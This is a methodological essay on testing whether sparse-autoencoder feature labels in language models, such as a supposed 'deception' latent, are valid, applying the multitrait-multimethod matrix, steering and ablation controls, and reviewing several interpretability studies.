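Adding any large enough vector will change a model's output. If steering with a deception latent increases false answers, the added vector may just have made the model worse at answering questions. The usual control is to steer with a random direction that impairs the model by the same amount.

Sadeghi and Becker used this control when they steered models toward "unknown" on factual questions. Among wrong answers that a model seldom repeated when asked again, steering increased the share of "I don't know" responses by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. Random directions increased it by 7, 9 and 1 points, so most of this effect was specific to the "unknown" direction. Where a model had answered wrongly but was able to produce the right answer, steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of the answers, while random directions corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. The 11% is therefore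 little evidence that steering helped the first model retrieve what it knew. These groups contained only 33 to 71 questions, so the percentages are imprecise.

Two directions can have the same side effect on neutral text but disrupt the task itself to different degrees. Researchers therefore also measure off-target effects on the task, as Wu and colleagues do with fluency and instruction-following and as RAVEL does with related facts. For testing a latent's label, the most informative off-target measures are neighbouring concepts. A latent labelled "deception" could outperform a random direction just by making the model secretive. If the label is right, the latent should increase false statements more than a secrecy latent does when their side effects on neutral text are matched, and it should not make the model withhold information that it would otherwise give truthfully.

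### Compensation by other components

Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled some of a model's attention layers, a later attention layer increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, so other components have made up the remaining 0.3.

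Part of this compensation may exist before anyone intervenes. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models judge statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting a neuron's signal, they varied it by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal value, 0 is halfway between the values for a true statement and its false counterpart, and −1 is the value for the counterpart. They then measured the contribution E of components further along:

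E(λ) = own + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the main signal in the untouched model and opposes it less as the signal fades. Of 81 downstream components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would not have followed such a line.

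Suppose that the main neuron contributes 3λ to the verdict and a counterweight contributes −λ. At the normal value of λ = 1, the total is 2. Setting λ to 0 lowers the total by 2, not 3, because the counterweight's contribution rises from −1 to 0, as though it were compensating for the ablation. The drop of 2 correctly measures how much the verdict depends on the signal, but it understates the neuron's direct contribution. A dose curve for the downstream components recovers both numbers, whereas a single ablation gives only the total effect.

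Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons and attention components, so the same law may not hold for SAE latents. A simpler, related problem arises when a dictionary splits the concept of deception across several latents, because ablating one leaves the others to carry the information. A null result from ablating a single latent is therefore weak evidence that the model does not use the concept, and researchers should ablate the related latents together before drawing that conclusion.

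### When detection and intervention disagree

Suppose a latent passes its detection tests for deception, including tests on new passages and tests that separate deception from secrecy and whispering, but steering with it does not make the model deceive anyone. The label may be wrong because the latent tracks something else that the tests failed to separate from deception. Or the label may cover two constructs, deceit in the text the model is reading and deceit by the model itself, and the latent may be a valid measure of only one.

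Steering can help to decide what a latent's label means, as it did for the "primary" latent. Strong steering with this latent made Gemma write "school" repeatedly and "primary" only occasionally, as if the preceding word had been "primary". This supports reading the label as "this word has just appeared" and counts against reading it as "write this word".

A latent for deceit in text might behave similarly. Steering with it could make a model suspicious of the user, or make it continue a story as though a character were lying. Either effect would support interpreting the latent as "someone here is deceiving someone", but would not support using it to detect the model's own lies. Conversely, a latent that made the model lie when steered could fail every detection test on stories about liars and still be a valid measure of the model's own deceit.

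This distinction can also be used to excuse a failed intervention, since almost any failure is compatible with some narrower label. To prevent this, researchers should write down what each construct predicts before they intervene. If they narrow the label afterwards, the failed test cannot count as evidence for the new label, which needs to be tested on new passages and prompts.

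## The multitrait-multimethod design applied to features

A latent labelled "deception" might instead track secrecy, whispering or fiction. To find out, a researcher has to measure those concepts as well as deception, and measure each in more than one way, since two scores can agree only because the same procedure produced both. The multitrait-multimethod matrix (MTMM) puts these comparisons in one table. Campbell and Fiske designed it for psychological tests in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), but the arithmetic works equally well for texts.

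### Four kinds of correlation

Campbell and Fiske treat every test as a combination of a trait and a method. A questionnaire about anxiety measures anxiety, but it also measures how readily people tick "yes", and both affect the score. To separate the two, an investigator measures several traits, each by several methods, and correlates every measure with every other. Each entry in the resulting matrix is one of four kinds:

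| | Same method | Different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Same trait | Reliability | Validity |
| Different traits | Same-method correlation | Cross-method correlation |

A 1937 study of rats, which Campbell and Fiske reanalyse, shows how misleading a single method can be. The experimenter measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel, and the two measures correlated 0.87, about as highly as each correlated with itself on a retest (0.83 and 0.92). These results alone would suggest that hunger and thirst are a single drive. But when measured with an obstruction box, they correlated only 0.54. Measurements from the two devices correlated only modestly, at 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst. Much of the 0.87 correlation therefore seems to come from using the wheel for both measures, since a rat that runs a lot will score high on both.

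Ratings of people show the same effect. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren rated one another on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive. Ratings of the four traits correlated between 0.63 and 0.78 with one another, but only between 0.10 and 0.16 with a word-association test of the same trait. In another study, attitudes towards fathers and towards bosses correlated 0.64 when interviewers measured both, but only 0.08 and 0.19 when one attitude came from the interview and the other from a checklist. The 0.64 is therefore weaker evidence for a general attitude to authority than it looks.

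### The criteria

Campbell and Fiske read the matrix by four criteria:

1. The validities should be significantly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
2. Each validity should exceed the cross-method correlations that involve either of its two measures.
3. Each validity should exceed the same-method correlations that involve either of its two measures.
4. The correlations among traits should show the same pattern whichever methods produce them.

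The first criterion requires convergent evidence, and the others require discriminant evidence. Published tests often failed the second criterion, though it may seem too obvious to state. In one study, peer ratings of intelligence correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of intelligence, which would look respectable on its own, but they also correlated 0.46 with an objective measure of effort. The third criterion is stricter, and most of the measures Campbell and Fiske collected failed it.

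Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, describe a simple index for the fourth criterion. One lists the correlations among the traits for each method, in the same order, and then correlates the two lists. A value near 1 means the pattern is the same for both methods.

### Factor models and their problems

Later psychologists wanted to estimate how much of each score comes from the trait and how much from the method. The usual model treats the score for trait t by method m as a sum:

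X = λT + γM + e

T is the trait factor, M is the method factor, and e is the remainder. Every variable except e has a variance of 1. If traits are unrelated to methods, the three parts of the variance add up to 1. With λ = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, for instance, 49% of the variance comes from the trait, 25% from the method and 26% from everything else.

This model often can't be estimated. Brannick and Spector (1990), in *Estimation Problems in the Block-Diagonal Model of the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, fitted it to 18 published matrices. The program failed to converge on 12, and 17 gave impossible results such as negative variances or correlations above 1. Small matrices don't contain enough information to estimate the model. With three traits and two methods, there are 15 correlations but 16 unknowns: six trait loadings, six method loadings, three correlations among traits and one between methods.

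The estimates can mislead even when they look reasonable. Marsh found in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* that supposed method factors had absorbed some of the trait variance. He got fewer impossible results when he dropped the method factors and let the residuals of scores from the same method correlate freely.

According to Marsh and colleagues, experts still disagree about which model to use. They return to Campbell and Fiske's criteria but measure each combination of trait and method with several indicators, so that they can remove measurement error and test each criterion statistically. Their example has 18,047 pupils, with five traits such as interest and self-concept, and five school subjects in place of methods. Correlations between the same trait in different subjects, the validities, averaged 0.43, compared with 0.15 for different traits in different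 subjects. However, the validities exceeded the correlations between different traits in the same subject by an average of only 0.04. A researcher with thousands of latents can easily use several indicators too, but for a first matrix with three concepts, reading the correlations directly is simpler and safer than fitting a factor model.

### From people to texts

To apply the design to SAE features, we replace people with texts and traits with concepts. The methods are ways of scoring a text for a concept, such as an SAE latent's activation, a supervised probe's output or a human rating.

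A latent has an activation on every token, but the matrix needs one score per text, so researchers usually take the average or the maximum. The maximum tends to rise with the length of the text, so latents for unrelated concepts can correlate just because the texts differ in length. This is method variance, much like the effect of a classmate who gives everybody high ratings.

Every method has to be applied to every concept. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses the name MTMM for a scheme that classifies nine metrics of language models' outputs, but the scheme gives each trait its own methods. For example, it measures instability with five kinds of change to the prompt, and breadth of viewpoint with prompts on contested questions. Since no method covers two traits, the scheme lacks the correlations between different traits measured by the same method, which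 would reveal method variance.

In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) built a crossed matrix with texts as the objects. They scored 5,001 Reddit posts on 26 psychological scales by two methods. One started from word lists and the other from patterns that a language model had extracted, though GPT-4o filled in the scales in both. The two methods' scores for the same scale correlated only 0.06 on average across posts, but their profiles of 26 scores for the same post correlated 0.71 on average.

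Harry and colleagues conclude that the methods capture the same constructs but with different calibrations. This is unlikely, because differences in the level or spread of scores don't affect a correlation. A simpler explanation is that some scales have higher typical scores than others. If both methods score nearly every post low on gambling and high on competence, the profiles will correlate even if neither method can distinguish between posts. For SAE features, researchers should therefore compute the correlations across texts, one pair of measures at a time.

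### What counts as a different method

Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum. Both are agreement between measurements of the same trait, made by the most similar methods for reliability and the most different methods for validity.

Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed are about as similar as two methods can be. They share the model's activations, the training text, the design and the sparsity penalty, so any bias from these will affect both. Their agreement therefore belongs on the reliability diagonal. *Case Study*, an online assessment of SAE features, sketches a matrix that counts two seeds as two methods, alongside probing and an analysis of the model's weights. It rightly notes that only the comparison between seeds has any data, but even perfect agreement between seeds would not be evidence of validity. The sketch also includes only one concept,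 so it could not provide discriminant evidence.

A supervised probe differs more from a latent, because it learns from labelled examples and an SAE does not, but the probe and the latent are still only partly independent. A linear probe and the SAE's encoder both compute a weighted sum of the entries of x, to which the encoder then applies ReLU. If the model's activations hardly distinguish a lie from a story, neither the probe nor the latent can do so. Both may also rely on the same shortcut, such as whispering, if liars whisper in both sets of training texts.

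Human ratings are more independent, because the raters read the text, not the activations. The raters should not see the latent's label or its top passages. For claims about the model's own deceit, though, the texts must be the model's own answers, and the researcher needs separate evidence of what the model knew.

Partly independent methods are still useful. Shared method variance tends to raise all the correlations between two methods, including the validities. Suppose it adds 0.10 to each, so that a validity rises from 0.50 to 0.60 and a correlation between different traits rises from 0.10 to 0.20. The validity is still higher by 0.40. Campbell and Fiske call this evidence of relative validity, and they doubt that researchers can usually hope for more.

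### A worked matrix

Suppose a researcher has latents labelled "deception" (D), "fiction" (F) and "negative sentiment" (N), and a supervised probe for each of the same concepts. She scores several hundred texts with all six and gets these invented correlations, with reliabilities in brackets and validities in bold:

| | D latent | F latent | N latent | D probe | F probe | N probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
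| D latent | (0.70) | | | | | |
| F latent | 0.50 | (0.80) | | | | |
| N latent | 0.35 | 0.30 | (0.75) | | | |
| D probe | **0.30** | 0.38 | 0.32 | (0.90) | | |
| F probe | 0.48 | **0.65** | 0.18 | 0.45 | (0.95) | |
| N probe | 0.33 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.25 | (0.93) |

Fiction and sentiment pass the first three criteria. The validity for fiction is 0.65, while the highest cross-method correlation with either fiction measure is 0.48 and the highest same-method correlation is 0.50. For sentiment, the validity is 0.60 and the corresponding highest correlations are 0.33 and 0.40.

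Deception passes only the first criterion. The deception latent and the deception probe correlate at 0.30, which is clearly above zero with several hundred texts. But the latent correlates more strongly with the fiction probe (0.48) and the sentiment probe (0.33), and the deception probe correlates more strongly with the other two latents than with the deception latent. All four same-method correlations that involve deception are also higher than 0.30. A researcher who had measured only the correlation between the deception latent and the deception probe might report it as support for the label.

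The deception latent is the least reliable of the six measures, but noise does not explain why it correlates more strongly with the fiction probe than with the deception probe. Correcting for attenuation raises its correlation with the deception probe to 0.38 and with the fiction probe to 0.59. In partial correlations, holding the fiction probe's score fixed lowers the latent's correlation with the deception probe from 0.30 to 0.11, while holding the deception probe's score fixed lowers its correlation with the fiction probe only from 0.48 to 0.40. The latent seems to track fiction, and it correlates with deception largely because the fictional texts contain a lot of deception.

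The fourth criterion does not reveal the problem, because deception and fiction have the highest correlation and fiction and sentiment the lowest whether the researcher uses the latents, the probes, or one of each. The index that Marsh and colleagues describe is 0.85 for the latents and the probes, although an index based on three correlations means little.

When two methods fail to converge, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering three explanations: neither method measures the trait, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The latent's correlation of 0.48 with the fiction probe suggests that the latent measures something else. But the deception probe correlates 0.45 with the fiction probe, so it may also be flawed. Human ratings of deception would help to decide between them. If the ratings correlated 0.70 with the deception probe and 0.25 with the latent,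 the latent would more likely be the faulty measure.

If the researcher had counted two seeds as two methods, she would have reached the opposite conclusion about the "deception" label. She would have treated the latents' reliabilities of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75 as validities. If the seeds behaved like parallel forms, the correlations between different concepts would have been about the same across seeds as within one SAE, so no higher than about 0.50. All three validities would have exceeded these correlations, so all three labels would have passed.

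The researcher should not draw conclusions from small differences between correlations in the matrix. By a standard approximation, she needs about 200 texts to have a good chance of detecting a difference between 0.48 and 0.30, but about 9,000 to detect one between 0.33 and 0.30. The approximation assumes normally distributed scores, but a latent's scores are mostly zero, so she should instead resample her texts many times to see how much the differences vary.

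### Rare latents have a ceiling

Psychologists usually design tests to produce a wide range of scores, but most latents are inactive nearly all the time. This limits how high a latent's correlation can be with anything that occurs more often.

Suppose we record only whether a latent fires on a token and whether the concept is present. The correlation between two such yes-or-no variables is called the phi coefficient, φ. Let the latent fire on a share p₁ of tokens and the concept be present on a larger share p₂. The correlation is highest if the concept is present every time the latent fires. The covariance is then p₁ − p₁p₂, and dividing it by the two standard deviations gives

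φ_max = √(p₁(1 − p₂) / (p₂(1 − p₁)))

Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, gives the general version. For a latent that fires on 0.2% of tokens and a concept present on 2%,

φ_max = √(0.002 × 0.98 / (0.02 × 0.998)) = 0.31

This latent would never give a false alarm, but its correlation with the concept could not exceed 0.31. Using activation strength instead of a binary value does not raise this limit, because activations are never negative and any variation in their strength lowers the correlation.

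One remedy is to divide φ by its maximum. Warrens shows that the result is a coefficient called Loevinger's H, which is 1 whenever the rarer event occurs only together with the commoner one. For a latent that is rarer than its concept, H is simply precision on a different scale:

H = (precision − p₂) / (1 − p₂)

In the earlier invented example, a deception latent fired on 200 of 100,000 passages, 190 of them deceptive, and missed 810 other deceptive passages. Its φ is 0.42, the maximum φ is 0.45, and H is 0.95. H is a fair summary if the claim is that the latent fires only on deception, but it is very misleading if the claim is that the latent detects deception, because H does not reflect the 810 misses. Warrens similarly argues that when two people judge whether something is present and one says "yes" more often than the other, they disagree, so a measure of their agreement should not reach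 1. Researchers should therefore report φ, its maximum and the latent's sensitivity together.

The ceiling also makes comparisons between concepts unfair. The latent that cannot exceed 0.31 with a concept on 2% of tokens could reach 0.71 with a rival concept on 0.4%. It might fail the second criterion just because the rival is rarer. The researcher can avoid this by choosing test texts in which the concepts are equally common. Campbell and Fiske give a related warning that correlations are hard to interpret if the sample covers a narrower range on some traits than on others.

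### Choosing latents and texts

When a researcher picks the latent that correlates best with a concept out of thousands, chance inflates that correlation. This mainly raises the validities in the matrix, because she selected the latent for its correlation with its own concept and not with the others. The error therefore makes the label look better supported than it is. To remove it, she has to compute the whole matrix on texts she did not use in the search, including some from new sources.

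Fiction often depicts lying, so even perfect measures of deception and fiction would correlate on a sample of ordinary text. The correlation of 0.50 between the two latents therefore isn't necessarily method variance. The deception latent still falls short, because a good measure of deception should correlate more highly with another measure of deception than with a measure of fiction.

The comparison is clearer if deception and fiction are unrelated in the sample. The researcher can arrange this by collecting equal numbers of deceptive stories, honest stories, deceptive factual texts and honest factual texts. Any remaining correlation between the latents then comes from the method or from a wrong label. This sample does not resemble the text that a model normally processes, so she should measure precision and sensitivity separately on natural text.

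This is impossible when one concept includes the other, as deception includes forgery. She then has to work out what correlation to expect. If forgery makes up half of all deceptions and both are rare, the formula for φ_max gives an expected correlation of about 0.71. A lower correlation between the two latents is a bad sign here, although it might look like good discriminant evidence. In the parent–child example, the absorbing dictionary's two latents never fire together, so their correlation is slightly below zero. Correlations between latents and human ratings would reveal the error.

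A dictionary may also spread one concept over several latents. Suppose a concept is present on 2% of tokens and each of four latents fires on a different quarter of them. Each latent fires on only 0.5% of tokens, so its correlation with the concept cannot exceed 0.50, but a score that counts a token whenever any of the four fires would correlate perfectly. The researcher should then enter the four latents in the matrix as one measure and label them as a group. She has to choose the group's members before seeing the test texts. If she also uses labelled examples to fit a weight to each latent, the group becomes a kind of supervised probe, and its agreement with another probe trained on the same examples is less convincing.

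### A separate table for steering

Steering does not fit into the matrix because each correlation there compares two scores for the same texts, and steering changes the model's output instead of scoring texts. Correlational and steering evidence can also disagree. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found that up to 77% of the features a degraded SAE had recovered, as judged by correlation, were causally inert. The figure was 9% even in an excellent SAE, and some inert latents matched the true direction almost perfectly.

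Interventions need a separate table, with latents as rows and outcomes as columns. Here is an invented example for the same three latents. Each number is the percentage-point change in the share of outputs that have the property in that column. The researcher has set the strength of each intervention so that all four damage the model's predictions on neutral text equally.

| Steered direction | False answers | Story-like text | Negative tone |
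|---|---|---|---|
| D latent | +6 | +31 | +9 |
| F latent | +4 | +38 | +3 |
| N latent | +5 | +2 | +42 |
| Random direction | +5 | +3 | +4 |

The selectivity of the effects matters more than their size. A selective latent mainly changes the outcome that its label names. Comparisons within a column are the safest, because some outcomes are easier to change than others. The fiction and sentiment latents each have the largest effect in their own column and hardly more effect than the random direction in the others. Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. The deception latent increases false answers by only one point more than the random direction does, but it makes the output much more story-like.

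*Case Study* proposes a similar table. The rows are three interventions (ablating the latent, setting it high, and ablating a neighbouring latent), and the columns are three tasks (the one the label names, a related one, and an unrelated one). According to the paper, even the best-studied features have data in only two of the nine cells, both for the task the label names. Without the other cells, researchers cannot tell a specific effect from a general one.

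Among thousands of latents, some will seem selective by chance, so a large table needs fresh prompts, just as the matrix needs fresh texts. Enkhbayar notes that interventions do not solve this multiple-testing problem.

### A protocol for testing a label

These steps combine the design with the changes that latents require:

1. Write down what the label claims. "Someone in this text is deceiving someone" needs texts as its objects, and "the model is deceiving the user" needs the model's own answers.
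2. Choose at least three concepts: the one in the label, a close rival that could explain the latent's top passages, and one that should be unrelated to both. Write down which of them should correlate and roughly how strongly.
3. Collect texts from several sources in which the concepts vary independently and are about equally common. Divide them into one set for choosing latents, one for training probes and one for the final test.
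4. Choose a latent or a group of latents for each concept, and decide how to turn token activations into a score for a text. Do not change these choices after opening the test set.
5. Score every test text for every concept with the latents, the probes and human raters who do not know the labels.
6. Estimate the reliabilities by matching latents across seeds, retraining the probes on different examples and comparing raters. Match the latents on texts outside the test set.
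7. Compute the full matrix, with an interval for each correlation and, where a latent is rare, the highest value that the correlation could have reached.
8. Apply the first two criteria to the correlations between latents and human ratings, and then to those between latents and probes. Use the third criterion to see how strong the method variance is.
9. If the label implies that the model uses the concept, fill in the steering table with matched side effects and a random direction. Add ablation at natural strength to test whether the model normally uses it.
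10. Publish the whole matrix, including the concepts that failed. If the results suggest a better label, test it on new texts.

Discriminant validity requires more evidence than convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske regard agreement between two clearly different methods as a satisfactory minimum for convergence. No fixed number of comparisons is enough to establish discriminant validity, because a measure that is distinct from two rival concepts may still be indistinguishable from a third. A supposed deception latent that is shown to measure neither fiction nor sentiment could still measure secrecy, so the choice of rivals matters more than their number.

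Several results would count against the label, though not all against the same claim:

- The latent hardly correlates with human ratings of the concept, although its reliability and firing rate would allow a much higher correlation. This counts against the claim that it detects the concept. If the latent's precision is high, a narrower label may still fit.
- The latent correlates with ratings of a rival concept at least as highly as with ratings of its own, on texts where the two concepts are unrelated. This is the strongest evidence in the matrix that the label names the wrong concept.
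- The latent agrees with the probe but not with the raters. The latent and the probe then probably share a shortcut in the activations or in the training texts.
- The correlation disappears on texts from a new source. The label then needs to name the narrower kind of text on which the latent works, or the feature of style that it really tracks.
- Steering changes a rival outcome as much as the one in the label, or changes the labelled outcome no more than a random direction does. This counts against the claim that the latent controls the named behaviour, but a latent that only detects the concept in text could give the same result.

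## Experiments that fill part of such a matrix

Several studies have measured many concepts on the same texts. Each fills some cells of the matrix, but none scores neighbouring concepts with SAE latents, probes and human raters together.

### Four concepts in generated sentences

The surest way to make concepts independent is to generate the texts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote a grammar that produces sentences with a chosen voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence in the science domain. The labels come from the grammar, so nobody has to rate the sentences. The researchers could also make two concepts correlate in the training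 text, such as by pairing science with positive sentiment, while keeping all four uncorrelated in the test sentences.

They trained several SAE designs on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, plus a linear probe for each of the eleven values. Each probe identified its own value almost perfectly and did no better than chance on the values of other concepts, which is close to ideal discriminant evidence. The best single latent for a value usually correlated with it much less than the probe did. The probes kept this advantage until the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the training text reached about 0.9.

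To find out why the latents fell short, the researchers trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the latents and recorded how important each latent was to each prediction. Let P be latent i's importance for concept j as a share of its importance for all concepts. The latent's disentanglement is

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. With four concepts, D is 1 for a latent that matters only for tense, 0.5 for one that matters equally for tense and voice, and 0 for one that matters equally for all four. Completeness reverses the roles. If Q is latent i's share of the total importance for concept j, then

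Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Qᵢⱼ log Qᵢⱼ

and the base is the number of latents. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, C is 1 for a concept that depends on one latent and 0.67 for a concept that depends equally on ten.

Every SAE design scored high on disentanglement, meaning that most latents responded to one concept, but relatively low on completeness, because each concept was spread over many latents. The performance of probes limited to k latents generally levelled off at about k = 10. With the ReLU SAEs it was still improving at k = 50, but those SAEs were hardly sparse, with about half of their latents active on a typical input.

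These results fill the cells that compare latents and probes with the true labels, both for the same concept and for different ones. They don't include the reliability of individual latents. The discriminant test was also easy, because latents for the past tense and science are much less likely to be confused than latents for deception and secrecy.

### Steering one concept and measuring the others

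Mueller and colleagues also filled a whole steering table. For each value, they set the most strongly correlated latent to five times its maximum activation and used probes on the model's final layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. They summarise the table with two ratios. Selectivity is the size of a latent's effect on its own value divided by the summed sizes of its effects on the values of other concepts. Independence divides the same numerator by the summed effects of the other concepts' latents on that value.

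These are the averages for two designs when science and positive sentiment correlated at only 0.1 in the training text:

| SAE | Explained variance | Independence | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, ReLU | 0.997 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-70M, TopK | 0.944 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B, ReLU | 0.986 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B, TopK | 0.781 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the unintended effects add up to four times the intended one. There are seven to nine unintended effects, depending on the concept, so a push that changed every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14. The ReLU latents on Gemma were only about twice as selective as such a push. Some latents did better than the averages, and the best one in one SAE reached 1.29. On both models, the SAE with the higher explained variance steered less selectively, so the table does not support choosing an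 SAE by its reconstruction.

The researchers had expected high selectivity because the disentanglement scores were high. Selectivity may have fallen short because the latents that detect a concept are not the ones that control it, but when the researchers chose latents by their gradient effect instead, the effects grew and selectivity fell slightly. A push of five times the maximum activation could also be unnaturally large and do general damage. The researchers cannot rule this out because they report no selectivity scores for a random direction.

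When the researchers steered with two latents at once, the effects were almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between latents do not explain the side effects. Suppose a science latent raises the log-odds of science by 3 and of positive sentiment by 1, and a sentiment latent raises them by 0.5 and 2. Together they raise them by 3.5 and 3. Neither latent is selective even though the two do not interact, so a lack of interaction is not evidence that latents control separate concepts.

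### A thousand concepts measured one way

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, studied concepts much closer to those safety researchers care about, but did not use SAEs. They had two language models write stories for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as truthfulness and lying, or compassion and cruelty. Each side of a pair has 1,000 stories, in five languages and ten genres, and each story shares its setup with one from the opposite side. The vector for a pair is the average activation on one side minus the average on the other. The method learns from labelled examples, so it belongs beside the probes in the matrix.

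The study is unusually thorough about reliability. The table gives ranges across three models. AUROC is the probability that a random story from one side scores higher than a random one from the other, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Stories per side | Median AUROC | Cosine between two independent vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

Classical test theory explains these numbers well. If each vector is the true difference plus independent noise, the cosine between two vectors acts as a reliability coefficient, and a vector's cosine with the true direction is roughly the square root of that coefficient. A vector computed from eight stories therefore has a cosine of only about 0.65 with the true direction. It can still classify well because much of the noise lies in directions along which the stories vary little. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts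 that using 16 times as many stories should raise a cosine of 0.39 to 0.91 and one of 0.47 to 0.93, which is exactly the observed range. Good classification is therefore weak evidence that a vector points in the right direction, even when sampling noise is the only source of error.

With 500 stories per side, two independent vectors agreed at 0.994 to 0.995. This is higher than the formula predicts from the eight-story figures, probably because these samples kept stories with the same setup together, which removes the noise from differences between setups.

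### Separating warmth from empathy

In one of the models, Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth (versus coldness) has a cosine of 0.943 with the vector for empathy (versus indifference). To check whether these were one direction measured twice, Scherbakov and colleagues split each concept's stories into halves and computed a vector from each half. They estimated the noise from the agreement between a concept's two vectors, adjusted to what the full set of stories would give. They compared each concept's vector from one half with its nearest neighbour's vector from the other half, so that shared sampling noise could not make the two look more alike. Finally, they converted both cosines to sines and divided the separation between the concepts by the noise.

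The warmth and empathy vectors have a cosine of 0.943, which corresponds to a sine of 0.33. If warmth's two halves have a cosine of 0.994, as is typical, the Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.997 for the full set, or a sine of about 0.08. The separation between the two vectors is then about four times the noise. This ratio exceeded 2.4 for every concept in all three models, so none of the vectors duplicates another.

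This correction removes only random error. If the story writers consistently gave warm characters more hugs and empathetic ones more questions, that difference would appear in both halves, and the two vectors would be reproducibly distinct whether or not the model represents two concepts. The researchers' results suggest that such effects can be large. The median cosine between vectors for the same concept was only about 0.87 when the stories came from different writers, about 0.92 when the genre changed, and about 0.95 when the language changed.

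For a typical concept, then, changing the writer moves the vector more than changing the concept from warmth to empathy does. If we treat the two writers as two methods, 0.87 is a validity coefficient and 0.943 is a correlation between different traits measured by the same method. Warmth would fail Campbell and Fiske's third criterion if its own validity coefficient is close to the median. Testing the second criterion requires the cosine between warmth in one writer's stories and empathy in the other's, which is easy to compute from the same data.

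The classification results don't establish what the vectors represent. Vectors from one writer's stories classified the other writer's stories with a median AUROC of at least 0.993, but the test always compared a concept with its opposite. An empathy vector would probably separate warm stories from cold ones nearly as well. A classifier that used only word counts had a median AUROC of 0.986, so vocabulary is also enough to separate most of the pairs, though the classifier did worse on truthfulness and lying, at 0.834. In ten pairs, the researchers replaced the 60 most distinctive words with neutral nouns, and eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.94 with the originals. The vectors therefore seldom depend on a few words, but they could still depend on a consistent style that the replacement didn't remove.

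A language model judge that was given the label checked the natural-text passages each vector ranked highest. It confirmed at least one highlighted phrase in about half of the passages. For steering, another judge scored only the target concept, so the table has only diagonal entries. The researchers acknowledge that a high score on one vector may come from a nearby or correlated direction.

### A physics model with known quantities

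Physicists can check labels against quantities that they measure or simulate. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* examines PolarBERT, a network that uses pulses of light in the IceCube detector in Antarctica to estimate the direction a neutrino came from. The events are simulated, so the researchers know the true direction and can directly calculate each event's brightness and share of noise-prone pulses. Their main SAE has 1,024 latents and explains 99.4% of the variance.

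The protocol has three stages, with thresholds that the researchers fixed before each held-out test:

1. For association, they look for latents that distinguish events with and without the concept at an AUROC of at least 0.75, and then retest them on new events.
2. For selectivity, they match the two groups of events on five nuisance variables, including the number of pulses and the total light, and compute the AUROC again.
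3. For causal relevance, they set the latent to zero, or give it the value it has in another class of event. They compare the result with the same intervention on 20 latents that fire about as often.

Matching the firing rate is important because removing a frequent latent disturbs more events than removing a rare one, whatever either of them represents.

The selectivity stage changed one latent's label and ruled out a label for another. The best latent for "clean" events, which contain few noise-prone pulses, had an AUROC of 0.91 on new events and 0.79 after matching. It also distinguished bright clean events from dim ones, with an AUROC of 0.82, so the researchers renamed it "bright-clean". For both this latent and a second one, clean events were about 15 times as common as usual among the strongest 1% of activations, so anyone labelling from top examples would probably have given both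 the same name. But the second latent had an AUROC of only 0.60, which fell to 0.51 after matching.

A latent that never gives a false alarm and fires on a share s of the positive cases has an AUROC of at most (1 + s)/2, so it must fire on at least half of those cases to reach the threshold of 0.75. The invented deception latent, with a precision of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.19, could reach only 0.60. It would fail as a detector, though a narrower label might still fit it.

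The researchers also added artificial noise-prone pulses to an event. The latent for noisy events became more active, and the bright-clean latent became less active. This is better evidence about detection than a correlation because the researchers controlled what differed between the two versions of the event.

A second method, principal component analysis, shows why it is necessary to test against several concepts. The tenth principal component separated clean events, noisy events and bright events from their opposites, each with an AUROC of about 0.85. Any one of those results might have led someone to name the component after that concept, but together they show that cleanliness and brightness vary along the same axis.

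The interventions gave different results for two outputs of the same network. Removing the bright-clean latent increased the error in the estimated direction by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing the control latents did. The researchers then trained a second output to predict the size of that error. Removing the same latent raised this prediction by roughly a third, and the latent passed the causal test in all four SAEs trained from different seeds. Anyone claiming that the model uses this latent therefore has to specify for which output.

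By contrast, a latent related to brightness had failed the selectivity stage, but removing it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees on clean events. Raising its activation also increased the error, so the direction output evidently depended on the latent staying near its normal value, and higher values did not function as a signal for "brighter". The size of the ablation effect alone would not have justified calling it a brightness feature.

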